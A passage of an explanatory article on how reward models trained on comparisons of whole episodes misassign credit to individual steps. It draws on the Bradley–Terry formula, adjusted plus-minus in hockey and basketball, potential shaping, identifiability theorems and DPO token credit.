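# How reward models trained on episode comparisons misassign credit to individual steps

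## From a comparison of two episodes to a reward for each step

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes in some behaviour, such as a chatbot's answer or a robot's movements, and outputs a number for how good that behaviour is. Developers train it on judgments, usually human ones, and then use its numbers to train a second model, the policy, which chooses what to do. The judgments often compare whole episodes, which are complete attempts at a task. A judge picks the better of two episodes without marking anything inside either one. But training the policy tends to go better with a number for every step, which is a single action within the episode, such as a move, a tool call or a line of reasoning. Developers therefore use the reward model to score single steps, even though it has learned only from comparisons of whole episodes.

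Many different sets of step scores add up to the same totals, so a reward model can predict every judgment in its training data and still credit the wrong step. Dividing responsibility for an outcome among the steps that led to it is called credit assignment. Sports analysts face a similar problem when they estimate each player's contribution from who was playing and how the score changed. They use nearly the same regression as the one inside a reward model, and they have been arguing about its failures for longer.

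### What the judge sees and what the policy needs

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code to fix a bug. The judge compares two attempts at the same bug and reports only which one it prefers. Each attempt, or episode, can be long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment in language models, puts agents' episodes at 10 to more than 100 turns. It cites one software-engineering set-up whose agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

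The simplest way to train 64 turns on one verdict is to give every turn the same credit. GRPO, a popular training algorithm, does this by comparing an attempt's outcome with the average outcome of a group of attempts at the same task and applying the difference to every token of the attempt. As Zhang points out, a wrong tool call at turn 3 then gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions that follow it. The method is still the default. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, calls an outcome reward spread over the whole episode "the workhorse" and lists turn-level credit as an open problem. The harm depends on where the errors fall. *InT* (2026), which looks at failed attempts at reasoning problems, found that more than 60% of first errors came after the 50th step, so an even penalty on those attempts punishes at least 50 correct steps along with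 the wrong one.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes iStar, a typical recent system that uses a reward model to score steps. The agent makes several attempts at a task, a checker ranks them by outcome, and the reward model trains on pairs of whole attempts, one good and one bad. The same reward model then scores every step the agent takes, and the agent learns from a weighted sum of the step score and the outcome. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, this raised the success rate from 77.4% with outcomes alone to 86.5%, without any step labels. Gains like this explain the interest in step rewards, but they measure the policy, which can improve even when the step rewards are partly wrong.

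### The Bradley–Terry formula

Nearly all such systems connect steps to verdicts in the same way. The reward model gives each step a reward, the rewards in an episode add up to its return, and the chance that the judge prefers episode 1 is the logistic function of the difference between the two returns, R₁ and R₂:

P(judge prefers episode 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

R₁ − R₂ is the log-odds of preferring episode 1. Equal returns give a 50% probability of preferring it, and leads of 1, 2 and 4 give 73%, 88% and 98%. This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, and it is closely related to the Elo rating in chess. Training adjusts the step rewards until the formula gives the highest possible probability to the judgments people actually made. A step's reward affects that probability only through its episode's total, and most of what can go wrong comes from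 this.

In iStar, the reward for a step is proportional to the logarithm of the step's probability under the reward model, given everything before it, divided by its probability under the agent's previous version. Because these logarithms add up over an episode, Liu and colleagues can show that training on pairs of whole episodes amounts to fitting a Bradley–Terry model with a reward at each step.

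The modern use of the formula goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Earlier researchers had asked people about whole episodes, but the judges in this study compared segments, which are short stretches of consecutive steps cut from an episode. The segments were clips of simulated robots and Atari games, one to two seconds long, and judges took three to five seconds over the average pair. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues found that the model learned more per clip but less per frame from longer clips, and they aimed for the shortest length at which judges no longer spent most of their time working out what was going on.

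A clip that short also limits how far credit can land from the right frame. Comparing whole episodes removes that limit, but a preference between episodes is easier to interpret because they usually start from the same task, whereas the clips generally started from different situations. Right-or-wrong outcome labels come from a program that runs the tests and marks each attempt separately as a pass or a fail. These labels don't distinguish a tidy pass from a sloppy one, and they produce a comparison only when someone pairs a pass with a fail, as iStar does. Training on any verdict about the whole episode is called outcome supervision, while training on judgments of individual steps is called process supervision.

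### A regression on step counts

Suppose for a moment that every step comes from a fixed list of types: run the tests, open a file, edit a line, and so on. Each type k has one reward, wₖ, wherever it occurs. An episode's return is then the number of steps of each type times the reward for that type, added up, and the formula becomes

log-odds of preferring episode 1 = w₁ × (difference in the count of type 1) + w₂ × (difference in the count of type 2) + …

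This is an ordinary logistic regression. The response is which episode won, the predictors are the differences in how often each type of step occurs, and the coefficients are the step rewards. If the agent runs the tests three times in episode 1 and once in episode 2, the predictor for "run the tests" is 2. If a type of step occurs equally often in both episodes, its predictor is 0 and the comparison gives no information about its reward.

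Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, treat the general case, in which a list of numerical features describes each step and the predictor is the difference between the two episodes' summed features. (For a language model, the features are usually the input to the network's last layer.) They prove that the estimated coefficients approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, but the proof measures distance using those same differences. If the paired episodes never differ on some combination of features, an error along that combination counts as zero distance, however large it is, so the guarantee does not cover it.

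If a whole episode gets a numerical score instead of a preference, the regression has the same predictors but a different response. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, regress an episode's total reward on counts of the situations and actions it contained. They note that one total does not generally reveal the rewards that went into it. The totals of many episodes can, provided the episodes contain different mixes of steps.

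### The same regression on the ice and on the court

Gramacy, Jensen and Taddy (2013), in *Estimating Player Contribution in Hockey with Regularized Logistic Regression*, fit this model to ice hockey. Their data are the 18,154 goals that National Hockey League teams scored at even strength, with neither side short of players through a penalty, over four regular seasons. Each goal is one row. The six home players on the ice, goalkeeper included, enter as +1, the six away players as −1, and the rest of the league's 1,467 players as 0. The response is which team scored:

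log-odds that the home team scored = α + (sum of the home players' coefficients) − (sum of the away players' coefficients)

The term α takes up whatever favours one side regardless of the players, such as playing at home, and in the fuller version of the model it also takes up the strength of the two teams. Set beside the reward model, the correspondence runs like this:

| | Hockey | Episode comparisons |
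|---|---|---|
| One row of data | a goal | a pair of episodes |
| Response | which team scored | which episode the judge preferred |
| Enters with a plus sign | home players on the ice | steps in episode 1 |
| Enters with a minus sign | away players on the ice | steps in episode 2 |
| Coefficient | a player's contribution | a step reward |

Hockey had plus-minus before anyone ran such regressions, and most fans still use it. A player's raw plus-minus is the number of goals the team scored while that player was on the ice, minus the number it conceded. Basketball does the same with points. The obvious defect is that a player's number also depends on who else is playing. In the 2024–25 basketball season, Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, the league's most valuable player, led with +888. According to the course notes *Lecture 4*, his Oklahoma City teammates Luguentz Dort (+561) and Isaiah Joe (+552),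 who was mostly a substitute, came second and third. Raw plus-minus gives everyone on the court the same credit for whatever happens, just as GRPO gives every token in an episode the same credit.

Statisticians call the raw figure a marginal effect because it averages over everything else that changes when the player comes on, whereas a partial effect holds the rest fixed. In a follow-up chapter, *Hockey Player Performance via Regularized Logistic Regression*, Gramacy, Taddy and Tian (2015) imagine that they join the Chicago Blackhawks and that the coach always plays them alongside the star defenceman Duncan Keith. Keith's plus-minus would fall and theirs would be far better than they deserved, though nobody's ability had changed. Sending Keith out with randomly chosen teammates would cleanly isolate his partial effect, but no coach will do that, so analysts use regression instead.

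Adjusted plus-minus is each player's coefficient in a regression of the score margin on who was playing for each side. In basketball, each row of data is a stint, a period between substitutions with the same ten players on the court, and the response is the margin per 100 possessions. According to Ilardi (2007), in *Adjusted Plus-Minus*, at least three people, including Ilardi, worked out the method independently in the early 2000s. Ilardi compares it to an epidemiologist separating the risks of smoking, asbestos and radon. On the 2024–25 data in *Lecture 4*, Gilgeous-Alexander keeps a rating of +10.3, while Dort drops to +1.9 and Derrick White of Boston goes from fourth place in the raw table to a rating slightly below zero. The new ranking also has oddities, such as placing Tobias Harris, Mouhamed Gueye and Devin Carter above Giannis Antetokounmpo and Nikola Jokić.

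One ambiguity in these ratings is easy to resolve. Every stint has five players on each side, so adding 10 to every player's rating changes no prediction, and least squares has no unique solution. Only differences between players' ratings are meaningful, because a rating on its own would measure what a team loses by playing four against five. Analysts fix a reference point, for instance by treating everyone with fewer than 250 minutes as interchangeable baseline players. Reward models have the same ambiguity whenever the two stretches of behaviour being compared are equally long, and Christiano and colleagues resolved it by shifting the learned rewards to average zero.

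The analogy between players and steps has limits. Hockey players act at the same time, and the coach largely decides who is on the ice, whereas steps happen in order and earlier ones affect later ones. For example, an agent that reproduces a bug sees an error message, which affects which file it opens next. A player's coefficient describes swapping one player for another in an otherwise unchanged line-up, but removing a step from an episode may make later steps impossible. *TrajEvolve* (2026) shows this in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. When a step is deleted from a successful episode and the rest are replayed, some later actions can no longer run.

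The other difference is that the reward model is a neural network. The hockey model has a separate coefficient for each player, whereas a reward model uses the same network weights to score every step from its text and what came before it. Changing the score of one step therefore also changes the scores of similar steps, including steps that were never in any comparison. This can determine scores that separate coefficients would leave undetermined, but it can also spread a mistake to similar steps. The fixed list of step types is itself a simplification, because an agent's steps rarely repeat word for word.

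### Two steps that always come together

The simplification still shows the problem most clearly. Suppose a coding agent can take two steps that matter. Step A, reproducing the bug before changing anything, has a true value of +2. Step B, rewriting the whole file, has a true value of −1 because a reviewer now has to read hundreds of changed lines. Suppose also that every episode in the training data contains both steps or neither, perhaps because the agent picked up the two habits together, and that the episodes are otherwise alike.

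An episode with both steps then beats an episode with neither by 2 − 1 = 1, so judges prefer it with log-odds 1, or 73% of the time. The reward model can fit these preferences with any two step rewards that add up to 1, including the true pair (2, −1) but also (0.5, 0.5) and (5, −4). All of these pairs give every comparison in the data the same probability, so more comparisons of the same sort would only make the estimate of the sum more precise. The same problem arises in rating hockey players. Gramacy and colleagues observe that if two players are always on the ice together when a goal is scored, the estimate for one can rise only if the estimate for the other falls.

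The candidates come apart on episodes that the data do not contain. Here is how often a judge would prefer each kind of episode to one with neither step, according to each pair of rewards:

| Rewards for A and B | Both steps | A alone | B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and −1 (true) | 73% | 88% | 27% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 73% | 62% | 62% |
| 5 and −4 | 73% | 99% | 2% |

If the reward model assigns 0.5 to reproducing the bug and 0.5 to rewriting the file, training will encourage the agent to rewrite files, a habit the judges dislike. If it assigns 5 and −4, both rewards are badly wrong, but an agent that maximizes them will still do the right thing by reproducing the bug and leaving the file alone. Some wrong step rewards therefore do more damage than others, and some may do none.

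### Three meanings of "correct credit"

People define a step's worth differently, so calling +2 the true worth of step A assumes a particular definition. Some of the disagreement about misassigned credit is about which of three quantities the reward model should have learned.

One is the true step reward, the amount the step itself adds to the return. The +2 and −1 above are of this kind.

Another is the advantage, which is how much better the step is than what the policy would do on average in the same situation, counting everything that happens afterwards. Advantage depends on the policy. If the agent reproduces the bug half the time and otherwise does something worth nothing, and neither choice affects later steps, the average is 1 and the advantage of step A is +1. If the agent is then trained until it always reproduces the bug, the advantage falls to 0 while the true reward stays at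 2. A step can also have a large advantage without earning any reward itself, as opening the right file may do because it makes later successes possible. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) use a stricter version that measures each step against the best possible policy, so that no step scores above zero. They argue that people's preferences follow this version more closely than they follow summed reward. On the robot tasks, with 1,400 simulated judgments, Christiano and colleagues' agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. They suggest that the learned reward had begun to credit behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, which is an error in estimating the true step reward but seems to have helped training.

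The remaining meaning is logical correctness, which is whether the step is valid reasoning or properly does what it sets out to do. A correct step can be useless. *TrajEvolve* follows an agent tasked with putting a clean knife on a side table, deletes its steps one at a time, and calls a step redundant if the task still succeeds without it. Four actions that ran without problems turn out to be redundant and get no credit. Failed episodes, in turn, often contain long runs of correct steps before the first error. *My FAULT* (2026) searches these episodes for the "decisive error step", the earliest one whose correction would most likely have turned the failure into a success. This criterion again concerns a step's consequences. Step B could be logically correct, with the rewritten file passing every test, and still be worth −1 to the people who have to review it.

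Zhang warns against combining such quantities into "an unspecified scalar called 'credit'", and proposes that anyone who claims to measure credit should specify the alternative action and what happens afterwards. The same step can score well compared with doing nothing and badly compared with what the agent usually does, and both scores can be correct.

### Four views and four disagreements

People who accept this arithmetic draw different conclusions from it. Some think correct totals are enough, because the return determines how good a policy is and errors within an episode can cancel. Some reject the formula because they think people don't judge an episode by adding up step rewards. Others want each step assessed separately, by humans or by experiment, because a judgment of the whole episode leaves out information about individual steps. And some researchers keep the whole-episode judgments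 but look for a better rule for dividing the total among the steps.

These views differ on four questions of fact. The most basic is whether real training episodes mix their steps enough for a regression to separate their effects, or whether steps often occur together too consistently for that, as A and B do in the example, a problem called collinearity. The second is how large context confounding is, meaning how much steps are blamed for the circumstances in which they appear, like a player who comes on only when the game is already lost. The third is whether regularization corrects these errors or merely hides them. It adds a penalty or prior that pulls estimates toward a default, so it always produces a single answer, but that answer may still be wrong. The fourth is the practical question of whether wrong step rewards produce a worse policy.

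## The view that correct totals are enough

One policy is better than another if its episodes have higher returns on average, so a reward model that gets every episode's return right also ranks every policy correctly, however it divides the returns among the steps. People who hold this view accept that step rewards learned from comparisons are often individually wrong. They think this is acceptable because errors in the step rewards can cancel when added up over an episode, and because there are theorems on how well a model trained on totals can judge policies that are absent from its data.

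### Step errors that cancel

Take a coding agent with three steps ahead of it: reproduce the bug, edit the file and submit. Suppose the true step rewards are 0, 0 and 1. Now give each situation the agent can be in an arbitrary number, called its potential and written Φ, with 0 for the end of the episode. Then change the reward of every step like this:

new reward = old reward + Φ(situation after the step) − Φ(situation before the step)

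If Φ is 0 at the start, 5 once the agent has reproduced the bug and −3 once it has edited the file, the rewards 0, 0 and 1 become 5, −8 and 4. All three are wrong, and the penalty on editing looks alarming, but they still add up to 1. Each potential along the way enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives in the situation, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Only the first one remains:

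new return = old return − Φ(start)

Two episodes that begin in the same situation therefore lose the same amount, so R₁ − R₂ is unchanged and the Bradley–Terry formula gives every comparison the same probability as before. No number of comparisons between complete attempts at this task could reveal the change.

The change, which researchers call potential shaping, also leaves the best policy the same, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. It lowers the sum of the rewards still to come by the potential of the agent's current situation, whatever the agent does from then on, so the best option stays the best. Once the agent in the example has reproduced the bug, giving up earns 0 under the true rewards and −5 under the changed ones. Editing and submitting earns 1 under the true rewards and −8 + 4 = −4 under the changed ones, so it is better by 1 in both cases. For the same reason, the change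 alters the reward of a step but not its advantage.

This assumes an agent that adds up its rewards to the end of the episode. If training maximized each step's own score, the agent would compare −8 with −5 and give up. Discounting, the common practice of giving later rewards less weight, can have the same effect. Suppose training multiplies the reward by 0.7 for each further step. Editing is then worth −8 + 0.7 × 4 = −5.2, which is worse than the −5 for giving up, whereas under the true rewards editing would still be worth 0.7. The shaping terms cancel under discounting only if the shaping formula discounts Φ(situation after the step) at the same rate, and people who judge whole episodes have no reason to discount the way a training algorithm does.

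### What comparisons can determine

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) identifies exactly which changes to step rewards cannot be detected from comparisons. It assumes a finite number of situations, unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of episodes, and judges who follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a known amount of noise. Under these conditions, the only undetectable changes are potential shaping with the same potential at every starting point and any change to the rewards of steps that no episode can reach. If judges only compare attempts at the same task, the potential can also differ between the starting points of different tasks, which is harmless because the agent does not choose its task.

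With complete data, then, anything about the reward that cannot be determined from the comparisons makes no difference to the best policy. This result depends on two conditions. The first is that the judges compare only complete episodes. Skalse and colleagues show that if the judges also compared arbitrary fragments, including a single step against nothing, their choices would determine the reward of every possible step exactly. The second is that the judges sometimes make mistakes. How often a judge prefers the worse episode shows how close the two returns are, so a judge that never errs, such as a program that ranks attempts by running tests, reveals only their order. Returns of 0, 1 and 1.5 have the same order as returns of 0, 1 and 10, but an agent choosing between a certain 1 and an even chance of the lowest or highest return should take the certain 1 in the first case and gamble in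 the second.

Steps that the agent could not reach during training matter if its surroundings change. If developers give the agent a tool that it lacked during training, the learned reward for using that tool can have any value.

Shaping does not explain the wrong rewards in the earlier example, where step A (reproducing the bug) is worth +2 and step B (rewriting the whole file) is worth −1. The wrong pairs, (0.5, 0.5) and (5, −4), are not shaped versions of (2, −1), because they give a different return to an episode with A alone. They fit the data only because it contains no such episodes, whereas Skalse and colleagues assume that no episodes are missing.

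### A constant added to every step

A constant added to every step reward cancels out when two episodes of equal length are compared, like the 10 added to every player's rating. If all episodes must have the same length, the constant is also harmless, because it is then a form of shaping whose potential depends on how many steps are left.

A constant error in the reward for each turn can change the behavior of an agent that decides when to stop. Suppose the true reward is 1 for fixing the bug and 0 otherwise, but the learned reward adds 0.1 per turn. A failure that lasts 100 turns then scores 10, more than the 7.4 for a success in 64 turns. If the error is −0.1 per turn instead, giving up after one turn scores −0.1, while the same success scores −5.4. Unlike shaping, this error shows up in comparisons if some pairs contain episodes of different lengths. If the episodes in every pair are equally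 long, shifting the rewards to average zero, as Christiano and colleagues did, sets the constant without evidence of its correct value.

### Judging policies that the data do not contain

Because real datasets are finite and training moves the policy away from the one that produced them, a reward model could predict totals well on its training episodes and badly on the new policy's. Efroni and colleagues had already shown for small problems that an agent can learn from totals alone, and that its shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved a much more general result in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025).

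Their theorem uses the idea of a state, a description of the situation that contains everything the rewards and the next state depend on, apart from the step itself. A single policy, which chooses each step by looking at the state alone, produces n episodes of H steps. Each episode comes with its total reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A learner picks, from a set ℛ of candidate reward models that includes the true one, the model r̂ whose step rewards best add up to these totals. Write J(π) for the average true return of a policy π, and Jr̂(π) for its average return according to r̂. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every policy π:

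|Jr̂(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) × √( C(π) × log(|ℛ|/δ) / n )

Here |ℛ| is the number of candidates, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". Quadrupling the number of episodes halves the error. C(π) measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all states and steps, of the probability that π reaches that state and takes that step to the probability that the data-collecting policy does so.

Surprisingly, C(π) concerns single steps rather than whole episodes. Suppose an agent faces 64 yes-or-no choices, the data-collecting policy made each one by coin toss, and the state records only which choice comes next. A new policy that always answers yes does so twice as often at each step as the data-collecting policy did, so C(π) is 2. But its complete episode appears on average only once in 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) training episodes. An analysis that compares whole episodes would therefore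 use 2⁶⁴ in place of the theorem's 2.

Jia and colleagues extend the result to comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The bound now applies to the error in the difference between two policies' returns, and it contains the extra factor V × e^(2V), where V is the largest possible return. This factor is about 7 if V is 1 and about 12,000 if V is 4. A large V allows returns to be far apart. The better episode then wins almost every time, so another win adds little information about the size of the gap.

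The proof has to rule out large step errors that cancel in the training episodes but not under the new policy. The data-collecting policy chooses actions based only on the current state, so among training episodes that pass through a particular state halfway, how an episode reached that state doesn't affect how it continues. Every common route to the state therefore occurs with every common continuation. If the reward model's errors before the state added up to +3 on some routes and 0 on others, the errors after it could not compensate for both, so some episodes would have wrong totals and the fit would be poor.

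So when the model fits well, the error accumulated on the way to a state is nearly the same for every common route to it. This error depends only on the state, so it is a potential, and each step's error is the difference between two potentials. These errors also cancel under a new policy, as long as it keeps to states and steps that are common in the data. The theorem therefore rests on the same cancellation as potential shaping. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this to simplify the proof, shifting each step's error by a function of the state. As restated in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026), this version reduces the factor H^(3/2) to H^(1/2), which for 64 steps is a drop from 512 to 8.

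Jia and colleagues conclude that if process supervision outperforms outcome supervision in practice, the likely cause is the training algorithms, not a lack of information in the totals.

### What it costs to see only totals

Ren and Xie calculate more precisely how many extra episodes a learner needs when it sees only totals. They let returns run from 0 to H and count the episodes needed to find a policy within ε of the best one. With totals, about H⁴ × C/ε² episodes are enough, where C is the coverage of the best policy, and some problems require about H⁴/ε². For learners that see every step reward, they cite a lower bound of H³/ε², so they conclude that learning from totals takes more episodes by a factor of H. To come within 10% of the maximum return in episodes of 64 steps, H⁴/ε² gives about 410,000 episodes and H³/ε² about 6,400, ignoring constants. The problem they use to show that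 H⁴/ε² can be necessary has only two options at each step and a state that records only the time. With comparisons in place of totals, the number of episodes that is enough grows with H and C in the same way, but the constants depend on how judges respond to differences in return.

All of this assumes that an episode's outcome is a sum. Ren and Xie also consider tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds, where the number of episodes needed can grow as 2^H even though C is at most 2. As with random guesses at a combination lock, almost every attempt fails, and a failure does not reveal which digits were right. According to their bound, getting the average shortfall below one eighth takes more than 260,000 episodes for 20 steps and more than 4 billion billion for 64. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) similarly shows that when a method samples complete outputs and can check only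 those, the number of checks must, in the worst case, grow in proportion to the coverage ratio for whole sequences.

A proof with one invalid line fails in this way, but the lock is a worst case. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 64 steps without an error in 53% of its attempts, so successes and failures are both common enough to learn from. Agents can also notice and repair mistakes, which the lock does not allow.

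Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, uses a different argument to derive an exponential data requirement. In this model, every further step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step, so the information the outcome gives about a step shrinks by a constant factor with each step in between. In an example of a semiconductor line with 10,000 test wafers, the final test can reveal the quality of stages up to about 47 stages back when the factor is 0.85, and 72 when it is 0.90. Extra data helps little, since doubling the number of wafers at 0.85 adds about four stages. Emadi explains that Jia and colleagues' theorem does not apply here, because the coverage ratio grows exponentially with the length of the process.

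Defenders of totals reply that if the quality of an early step barely affects the outcome, misjudging that step barely changes the return of a policy that otherwise acts like the data-collecting policy. The loss becomes serious only for a policy that acts well enough later to benefit from a good start.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that gather new episodes as they learn, instead of the fixed sets of episodes considered so far. When good coverage is possible, its algorithm needs only about H times as many episodes as a comparable method with step rewards, and it also works with comparisons. But a simple reward formula that greatly helps a learner with step rewards can be almost useless to one that sees only totals. The paper constructs two-step problems, with rewards that depend on d numerical features, in which a learner with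 step rewards needs about d²/ε² episodes and a learner with totals needs a number that grows exponentially in d.

Chen and colleagues also show that fitting the reward model first and exploring afterwards can fail. A wrong reward model can keep leading the agent to places where it learns nothing that would correct the model, and in the worst case no number of episodes is enough. Their algorithm instead fits the rewards and the predictions of future return together. Developers usually train a reward model and then train a policy against it, which is the order that fails in Chen and colleagues' example, although they can reduce the danger by collecting new judgments as the policy changes.

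Two results from 2026 on related problems suggest that learning from totals alone takes moderately more examples. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) considers a learner that tries to reproduce an expert's answers. The number of examples it needs does not depend on the length of the expert's chain of reasoning if it sees the whole chain, but can grow with that length at almost any rate up to linear if it sees only final answers. Episode comparisons fall between these cases, because the learner sees all the steps but has no expert's chain to copy.

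*The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis (Guo, 2026), studies learning to check a chain of n steps. Guo's theorem says that learning from final labels takes about n/ln n times as many examples as learning from step labels, which is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. However, the two error bounds in the theorem differ only by a logarithm, so this ratio does not follow from them. Guo's measurement is better evidence. On a set of mathematics problems with about 14 steps each, step labels reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of 4.8, compared with the formula's prediction of 5.4.

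### Two batches that do not mix

Steps A and B are a useful test of Jia and colleagues' theorem because coverage can look excellent even when the data leave the important question open. The agent first decides whether to do A and then whether to do B, and the state records only which decision comes next. One dataset comes from a policy that makes each decision by coin toss. The other pools two equal-sized batches, one from an agent that always does both steps and one from an agent that does neither.

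| Episode | Share with coin tosses | Share in pooled batches | True return | Return if A = 0.5, B = 0.5 | Return if A = 5, B = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 25% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 25% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 25% | 0% | 2 | 0.5 | 5 |
| B alone | 25% | 0% | −1 | 0.5 | −4 |

The best policy does A and leaves out B. In both datasets, half the episodes contain A and half leave out B, so the best policy's coverage ratio is 2 in both. As the coin-toss data grow, the policy's estimated return approaches the true value of 2, which the theorem seems to guarantee for both datasets. With the pooled data, however, the wrong pairs of rewards still fit perfectly, and they put the policy's return at 0.5 or 5. The pair (0.5, 0.5) also ranks the policy below doing both A and B.

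The theorem is still correct, because the pooled data violate one of its assumptions. It assumes that all the episodes come from one policy that chooses actions based only on the state. Every agent is in the same state at the second decision, so such a policy would do B equally often whether or not it had done A. In the pooled data, agents always do B after A and never do B otherwise. Each batch satisfies the assumption separately, but the mixture does not, so the proof fails at the step that requires every way of reaching a state to occur with every way of continuing from it. With the rewards (5, −4), the error of −3 on B always cancels the error of +3 on A.

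Adding to the state whether the agent has done A makes the assumption hold, since a single policy could then have produced the pooled data. But that policy always does B after A, so calculating the best policy's coverage means dividing by zero, and the theorem guarantees nothing. Whether or not the state records A, the data lack episodes with one step but not the other. A few such episodes would in principle settle how to divide credit between the steps, but the estimate would be noisy.

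Language models are like the enlarged-state case. Their state is usually the whole text so far, which records every earlier choice, so only one route leads to each state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage ratio for steps is then essentially the ratio for whole episodes, so in the example of 64 choices it rises from 2 back to 2⁶⁴. They expect the theorem to help more in areas such as robotics, where many routes lead to the same state. The ratio can be too pessimistic, because a reward model that treats similar texts alike does not need to be trained on each of them. Ren and Xie mention less strict measures of coverage that account for this.

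A coding agent falls in between. The current contents of the files may determine most of what matters for the rest of the task, and many sequences of steps lead to the same files. But the agent that produced the data could read its whole transcript. Reproducing a bug may not change the files, yet still make the agent more likely to rewrite one of them later. Such a dependence on earlier steps violates the theorem's assumption, as the pooled batches do.

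### Credit for single tokens

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons, using the language model itself as the reward model. If π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the model gives to a response y before and after training, DPO treats β × log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the return of the response, where β is a constant, and fits the Bradley–Terry formula. Like the return in iStar, this return is a sum of logarithms, here with one term for each token.

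Rafailov and colleagues argued in 2024 that these terms are meaningful credit for single tokens, although the judges compared only whole responses. The algebra supports them under ideal conditions. DPO aims at the policy with the best balance between a high return and staying close to the original model. From the standard equations for that policy, which Yuan and colleagues set out, it follows that

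β × log(π/π₀) for a token = true reward of the token + V(text after it) − V(text before it)

where V is the best balance achievable from that point on. This is potential shaping, with V as the potential. Moreover, the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1, so if the model has the right return for every possible response, there is only one way to score the tokens. As an illustration, Rafailov and colleagues took a summary of an online post, planted errors in it, and showed that the scores of a DPO-trained model fell at the wrong details and changed little elsewhere.

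Real training data contain only a few of the possible responses, so the problem of the two batches returns. Suppose the original model does A and B independently, each half the time, and judges only compare responses with both steps to responses with neither. One trained model does A 50% of the time and B 80% of the time, while another does A 80% of the time and B 50% of the time. Both models produce the two steps together with probability 40% and neither step with probability 10%, so DPO gives them the same loss. Yet the first model gives all the credit to B and the second gives it all to A. Their behavior also differs, since the first does B alone in 40% of its responses and the second in only 10%.

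Razin and colleagues replied in 2025 with experiments on trained models. They compared DPO-style scores with ordinary reward models built from the same language models and trained on the same comparisons. The DPO-style scores were worse at ranking responses whose wording differed from the training data, such as paraphrases. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the fact that DPO raises a response's score by making particular tokens more probable, which ties what the model learns to the wording. They tested rankings of whole responses and did not measure credit for single tokens. But the case for token credit assumes that the totals are correct, and if rewording a response makes its total wrong, the algebra gives no reason to trust the scores of its tokens.

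## The view that human judgments are not sums of step rewards

The theorems about totals assume that judges choose between episodes by comparing the sums of their step rewards. Some researchers think that people compare behaviour differently, especially when they see only a short segment. If so, the regression is fitting the wrong quantity, and extra comparisons would make the estimated step rewards more precise but no closer to the true ones.

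### Summed reward and regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two accounts of how people choose between segments. On the usual account, judges go by partial return, which is the sum of the true rewards inside the segment:

log-odds of preferring segment 1 = (partial return of 1) − (partial return of 2)

On the account that Knox and colleagues favour, judges go by regret, which is how far the steps in a segment fall short of the best steps available:

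log-odds of preferring segment 1 = (regret of 2) − (regret of 1)

Write V* for the highest return that an agent can still expect from a given state onwards. A step's regret is V* before the step, minus what the agent can expect once it has chosen the step, provided it makes no further mistakes. If chance plays no part, the regrets in a segment add up to

regret = V*(first state) − (partial return + V*(last state))

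Suppose a delivery van is five squares from its destination and receives a reward of -1 for every move. Two segments each show it driving two squares, one towards the destination and the other away from it.

| | Partial return | V* at the start | V* at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two moves towards | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Two moves away | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

The partial returns are equal, so the usual formula predicts that judges will split evenly. The regret formula predicts that 98% will choose the van going the right way. Knox and colleagues give another example, in which one car is speeding towards a brick wall and another has just avoided a crash with only a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return because its crash happens after the segment ends.

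The disagreement mostly disappears when judges compare complete episodes. If both episodes start in the same state and chance plays no part, V* is the same at both starts and zero at both ends, so the difference in regret is exactly the difference in return. But single steps still have different values under the two accounts. A move away from the destination has a true reward of −1 and an advantage of −2 under the best policy, while a move towards it has a true reward of −1 and an advantage of 0. The two sets of values differ only by potential shaping, so comparisons of complete attempts at one task cannot show which set the judges had in mind.

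Regret-based judgments would also be more informative in some cases. If a judge compares segments by partial return and never errs, the comparisons show only the order of the returns, which is not enough to determine whether a gamble is worth taking. A judge who compares by regret approves of a gamble only if it is a good bet. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based comparisons of all possible segments always determine which policies are best, even if the judges make no errors.

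### What people chose in the delivery game

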